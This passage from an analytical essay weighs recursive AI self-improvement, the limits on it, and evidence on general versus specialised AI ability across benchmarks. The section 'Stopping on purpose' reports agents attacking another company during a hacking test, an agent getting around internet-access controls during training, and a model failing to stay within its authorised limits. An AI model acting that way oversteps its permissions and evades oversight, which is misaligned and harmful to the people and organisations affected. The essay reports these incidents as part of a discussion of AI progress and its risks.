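More capability raises the limit, but AI also needs enough efficiency to get near it. Tadepalli shows that progress keeps accelerating without more people or computers only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles both the limit and the supply of AI labour. He calls the number of doublings produced by each doubling of effort the *return*. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). With an efficiency return of 1.07, doubling research effort yields about 2.1 times as much AI labour, which is just enough to keep progress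 accelerating. At 0.45, it yields less than 1.4 times as much, and progress slows.

In simulations that allowed for this uncertainty, progress kept accelerating 49 per cent of the time. The share was 0 per cent in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains, and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. We therefore need better measurements of efficiency more than another estimate of the overall chance. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could stop the acceleration even if both returns were high enough.

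Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a simpler test, which works like the reproduction number of a disease:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much an improvement in AI could increase the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ is now the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose $a$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 1. If half the gain remains, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.5 and improvements build on one another. If slow human review leaves only a quarter, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 0.75 and the effects of improvements die away.

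Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues (2026) independently found a closely related threshold using methods from economics. He also shows that the threshold isn't tied to a particular level of ability. Self-amplifying progress could begin while AI is worse than people at most tasks, or fail to begin even when it is much better. More money and computing power can also speed up research, so METR's finding of a doubled pace isn't enough to show that progress would sustain itself.

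### Where self-improvement would end

Even progress that speeds itself up must eventually stop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes conceptual limits on ability, such as perfect play in noughts and crosses, from practical ones, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. With either kind of limit, growth may look exponential or faster for a long time and then level off.

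Ord adds a limit on speed that many models overlook. Each round of self-improvement takes time, because somebody or something has to design, train and test the next system. He calls this the *generation time*. In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so every doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months. There would be infinitely many doublings within four years:

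$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

If a new generation could never take less than three months, the first four doublings would still take 3.75 years. After that, speed would double every three months, so computers would become 16 times as fast each year but never infinitely fast. Ord proved that, however large each improvement is, ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero.

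Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about ability. If a research method can raise ability only to some maximum, progress gets harder near that maximum until $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ falls below 1 and improvements stop building on one another. A new method could then raise the maximum.

None of these limits has any obvious connection with human ability. A method's maximum could be near the level of the best experts, but the mathematics doesn't make that more likely than a maximum far above or below it.

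### Stopping on purpose

Developers can also stop before they reach a technical limit. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent got around controls on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

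The halt didn't last. By late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports.

A longer halt would count as one of Chalmers's defeaters, and it might well happen near human level. A system that can break into a company's computers as well as an expert can poses dangers that a weaker one doesn't, so governments and developers have more reason to intervene at about that point. If they did, public measures of progress would level off near human ability even though the systems could have improved further. Researchers would need to know what developers had chosen not to train or release before treating the plateau as evidence of a natural limit.

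## Whether one system becomes strong in most domains

Even if AI progress does not stop near the human level, a system could surpass every mathematician and still be unable to load a dishwasher. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires breadth, so separate programs that each outperform humans in one domain would not qualify.

The two sides of the dispute about premise 2 make different predictions. If ability is general, whatever makes a system better at mathematics should also help it with law and biology, and broad systems should eventually overtake programs built for one task. If ability is specialised, a system should improve mainly at what its developers train it to do, and programs built for one task should keep their lead. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this lead to last because a specialised program can devote all its resources to its task.

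### What a common factor can show

Researchers have tested the first prediction by treating AI models like people who sit a set of exams. They look for a single number for each model that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in scores. If there are $k$ tests, and every pair of them has the same correlation $r$, the best such number accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

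With five tests, the share is 20 per cent if they are unrelated ($r = 0$) and 90 per cent if the correlation $r$ is 0.875.

That is the share Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* for 19 models on five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower share, about half, for a wider collection of tests that included video, computer use and a factory-building game. The share for people on mental tests is usually 40 to 60 per cent.

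Epoch AI also compared how pairs of tests rank the same models. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, the median was 0.79 for two tests in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. A programming test therefore predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test does.

However, developers could produce all these results without any ability carrying over from one subject to another. Suppose a company doubles its spending on mathematics, law and programming every year, and training in one subject doesn't improve the other two. Its models would still improve at all three, and the scores would be highly correlated. Epoch AI calls this a "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" one in which a single ability drives everything, and accepts that benchmark scores look much the same in both.

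Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 (2019) will score below Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) on almost any test. Krakauer allowed for this by asking whether each model did better or worse than expected for its release date, and the common factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. That is still high, but this correction doesn't account for differences in developers' budgets. A rich developer can spend more on every subject than a poor one does in the same month. Developers also train on much of the same text and tune their models to the same well-known tests.

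When Krakauer removed the common factor, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of arithmetic rather than evidence that models trade one ability against another. If we measure a model's results against its own general level, any result above that level has to be balanced by others below it. With five tests that contribute about equally, the average correlation must be close to −1/4, whatever the models are like. The exceptions are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science still rose together, as did school arithmetic and programming, so there seem to be two groups of abilities beneath the general one.

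Krakauer thinks models' abilities have become more diverse since developers began training them to reason at length. On a set of four tests, a common factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. But the 64 per cent figure comes from only four models, and even random scores would often give a figure about that high.

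Epoch AI also found a second factor, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models had the most of it. These models were unusually good at long computer tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The factor was barely distinguishable from chance. Epoch AI took it as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. The weakness in mathematics has since largely gone, as Claude's results on the 2026 Olympiad below show. We can't tell from the scores whether Anthropic trained for mathematics or other improvements carried over.

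The number of factors also depends on which tests researchers include. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors and another that found only one. It argues that a fair answer requires tests that cover the full range of abilities, and that psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people.

Even a perfect correlation between models' scores in different domains would not show that the models exceed people in every domain. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 on office work, while people score 40 on mathematics and 70 on office work. The models' two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but every model is ahead of people at mathematics and far behind at office work. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises this problem for any attempt to put people and models on one scale, because some tests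 are trivial for people and hard for AI.

### How generalists caught up in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad has been the clearest test of the second prediction, that broad systems will overtake specialists. The contest gives school students six very hard problems, worth 7 points each.

| Year | AI systems | Score out of 42 | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Formal languages, with two to three days of computation |
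| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model | 35 each | Within the contest's time limit, with Gemini writing in ordinary language |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each | Within a set time limit |

Google DeepMind's 2024 systems were specialists, one built for formal proofs and another for geometry (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*). A year later, DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general language model (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The model needed no translation into a formal language, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think Achieves Gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025). Five human contestants still beat it with perfect scores (Dawn, 2025).

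The perfect AI scores came in July 2026, when only 7 of the 666 human contestants achieved one. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, announced the scores, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Deedy Das, an investor, reported full marks for four more systems, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents marked those answers, while the organisers marked the two companies' entries.

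Unofficial tests can disagree. Das gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 all 42 points, but it scored 35 in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a test by Cline, which makes programming tools. In Cline's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41, while the human median was 16. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are general models that people also use to write software and draft letters.

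Specialised systems therefore held their lead for only about a year. But the general model that overtook them had some specialised preparation. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as saying that it gave Gemini a selected collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. Two months later, a version of the same model reached gold-medal level at a world programming final, as Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. One system can clearly perform at a very high level in both fields, but we can't tell from the medals how much the mathematics helped with the programming.

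They also don't refute the argument about resources. A fair test would compare a general model with a mathematics-only system that had the same computing power and data. One of Das's four systems came from Axiom Math, a mathematics start-up, and it tied with the general models on full marks, 42, so the contest can't rank them.

### Proteins and borrowed tools

In biology, by contrast, the leading systems have so far been specialized. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 it became accurate enough to rival laboratory measurements for many proteins, and its successors are still dedicated systems. The task suits a specialized system because the answer is a set of positions for thousands of atoms, which people don't normally write down in sentences. DeepMind also designed the network around the geometry of molecules.

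Within biochemistry, though, a broader system has outperformed narrower ones. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, as well as proteins. It predicted how drugs attach to proteins more accurately than earlier programs built only for that task. So the most successful specialist system is becoming less specialised, although it still can't discuss its results.

A language model can send a protein sequence to AlphaFold, read the predicted shape and suggest an experiment, just as it can pass a chess position to a chess program. To its user, the combination is one system with expert knowledge of both protein structure and chess.

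Access to a tool like AlphaFold doesn't by itself make an AI system better than a biologist, because the biologist can use the same tool. AlphaFold improves both their predictions equally, so the combined system surpasses the biologist only if its general model is better at choosing what to predict and interpreting the results.

### Long tasks on a computer

GPT-5.6 Sol, which got full marks on Cline's version of the Olympiad, often fails at office work. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can do 108 long jobs on a computer, such as submitting an expense claim or filling in a visa form. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per job, according to Epoch AI. The jobs have an average of about 27 checkpoints, and a system must pass all of a job's checkpoints to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol completes 27.34 per cent of the jobs, according to *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, a data company that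 helped to develop the test.

The best result in June 2026 was 20.6 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.8. By late November, Claude Opus 5 was first in Snorkel AI's table with 44.33 per cent. The table also has a second entry for Opus 5 with the same settings, at 31.43 per cent, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain the difference. The scores may differ because the test's June and August releases have different tasks and grading, which Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, calls the main trap in comparing scores. The improvement since June is therefore between about 11 and 24 percentage points, or roughly 2 to 5 points a month.

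Anthropic's own figures suggest the lower end. Vellum, a software company, lists Anthropic's results on the August tasks as 36.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5 (released in June), 39.6 for Opus 5 and 41.7 for Fable 5.1 (released in September). From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the gain was about 2 points a month. Steel.dev warns that Anthropic modified some tasks for the Fable 5.1 run, which makes its result hard to compare with other companies' scores.

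Opus 5 also earns partial credit of 77.67 per cent in its best run. If it failed checkpoints at random, it would complete only about one job in a thousand ($0.7767^{27} \approx 0.001$). It completes 44 per cent, so its failures must be concentrated in certain jobs. On the jobs it doesn't finish, it still gets about 60 per cent of the credit. Snorkel AI says agents are weakest at tracking information that changes or isn't on the screen. They repeat earlier work or follow outdated plans, and even the best agents finish almost none of the longest jobs.

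A score of 100 per cent would probably be well above human level. People completed 72.4 per cent of the tasks in the original OSWorld, which are shorter, according to gentic.news. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that the best agent had reached 90.2 per cent by August 2026. AI has therefore overtaken people at short computer tasks but still fails most long ones.

Snorkel AI also lists the leading models on tests of particular kinds of work.

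| Work tested | Leading model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific workflows | GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% |
| Legal work | Gemini 4 Argon | 46.0% |
| Senior-level software engineering | Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.3% |
| Insurance underwriting | Grok 4.7 | 30.5% |
| Manufacturing decisions | Muse Wonder | 27.8% |
| Financial models in spreadsheets | GPT-6 Astra | 15.8% |

Models from five companies lead in at least one field, which fits the view that gains follow each developer's efforts. But some leads are tiny, such as in underwriting, where the top three models are within half a percentage point of one another. All the leaders are general models rather than specialised programs. The list has no human scores, and the tests differ in difficulty, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is worse than people at that kind of work.

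### Robots and learning on the job

Robots are still far behind people at physical work, where ability is harder to measure. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had never trained, though it made many mistakes. Most of its training examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web. It did worse when the company left out the other robots' recordings, which is some evidence that physical skills carry over from one body to another.

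The gap in physical skill is closing, but it is hard to say how fast because developers mostly test their own robots on their own tasks. A robot that folds one company's towels may fail with another's. The slow start fits the specialised view, because recordings of robots are much scarcer than text. It would also fit the general view if robots improved quickly once they had enough recordings to connect what they have learned from text and video to the movements of an arm.

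People also learn while they work. An accountant who hears once that a client pays late will remember it next year. After a hundred sets of accounts, the accountant will be faster and make fewer mistakes. Most language models stop changing when their developers release them. They can keep notes, and the ARC-AGI-3 games show that they can work out new rules within a session, but reading a note doesn't improve their work the way practice improves an accountant's.

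Snorkel AI's website lists a test of this ability, Continual Learning Bench, which measures improvement over a series of connected tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest score, 0.196, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.189. Both models are well behind the current generation. Newer models may have done no better or may not have been tested, so these scores don't show how fast models are improving.

### Experts inside one network

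Many of the largest language models use a design called *mixture of experts*. Each layer contains sub-networks, called "experts", and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. The main reason for the design is to reduce calculation. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks 4, the model does a sixteenth of the calculation that using all 64 would take.

Training determines how the experts in a mixture-of-experts model divide the work, and the division needn't follow subjects such as law or chemistry. In 2024, the French company Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model and found no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts the router picked. The choice seemed to depend more on features such as grammar and the layout of computer code. Other models may divide their work differently.

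Researchers could test this by switching off experts. If removing a few destroyed a model's ability in law but left its ability in chemistry intact, the model would be much like a bundle of specialists. If removing any of them made the model slightly worse at everything, it would be using the same parts for different subjects. Bostrom's definition is about what an intellect can do, so either kind of model could meet it.

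The arrangement matters more for how a system becomes strong in most domains, because an improvement in one subject can help others only through shared parts. A single network may also have an advantage on problems that cross subjects. In a patent dispute over a drug, for example, the legal argument may depend on a detail of the chemistry. A single network can combine the law and the chemistry at every layer, while separate systems have to send the detail in messages, and the system handling the law may fail to request it.

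### Leaving a subject out of training

Developers could test the two views by leaving a subject out of training. Suppose a company trains a small model and a large one on all its data, then trains another copy of each without any organic chemistry. It gives all four the same chemistry textbook during the test, because a model can't work out the names of compounds from general ability alone. The table gives invented scores for the two possible outcomes.

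| Training | Small model | Large model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| No chemistry, if ability is general | 10% | 42% | 32 points |
| No chemistry, if ability is specialised | 10% | 13% | 3 points |

The models without chemistry get 80 per cent of the gain from scale in the general case and less than 8 per cent in the specialised case. The company would have to repeat this with several subjects, because organic chemistry may have more in common with the rest of the training data than, say, cooking or contract law does.

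The hard part is removing the subject from the training data. Chemistry turns up in medical papers, crime novels and shampoo labels, so a filter would miss some of it, and a strict filter would also remove a lot of biology. Testers could avoid this by inventing a subject, such as the law of a fictional country with unfamiliar ideas about property, and not publishing it until the test is over.

Epoch AI suggests a cheaper test that needs no new training. Researchers would find an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained on and check whether models with higher general scores also do better on it. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make ability look more uneven than it is. Developers know what they trained on, so they are best placed to run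 either test.

If learning in one subject carried over little to others, developers could still build a broad system by training it on one subject after another. Epoch AI doubts this approach has any limit in principle, but thinks every improvement would have to be paid for, so progress would last only as long as the investment did. Progress would probably be slowest in fields such as diplomacy and business strategy, which have few recorded decisions to train on.
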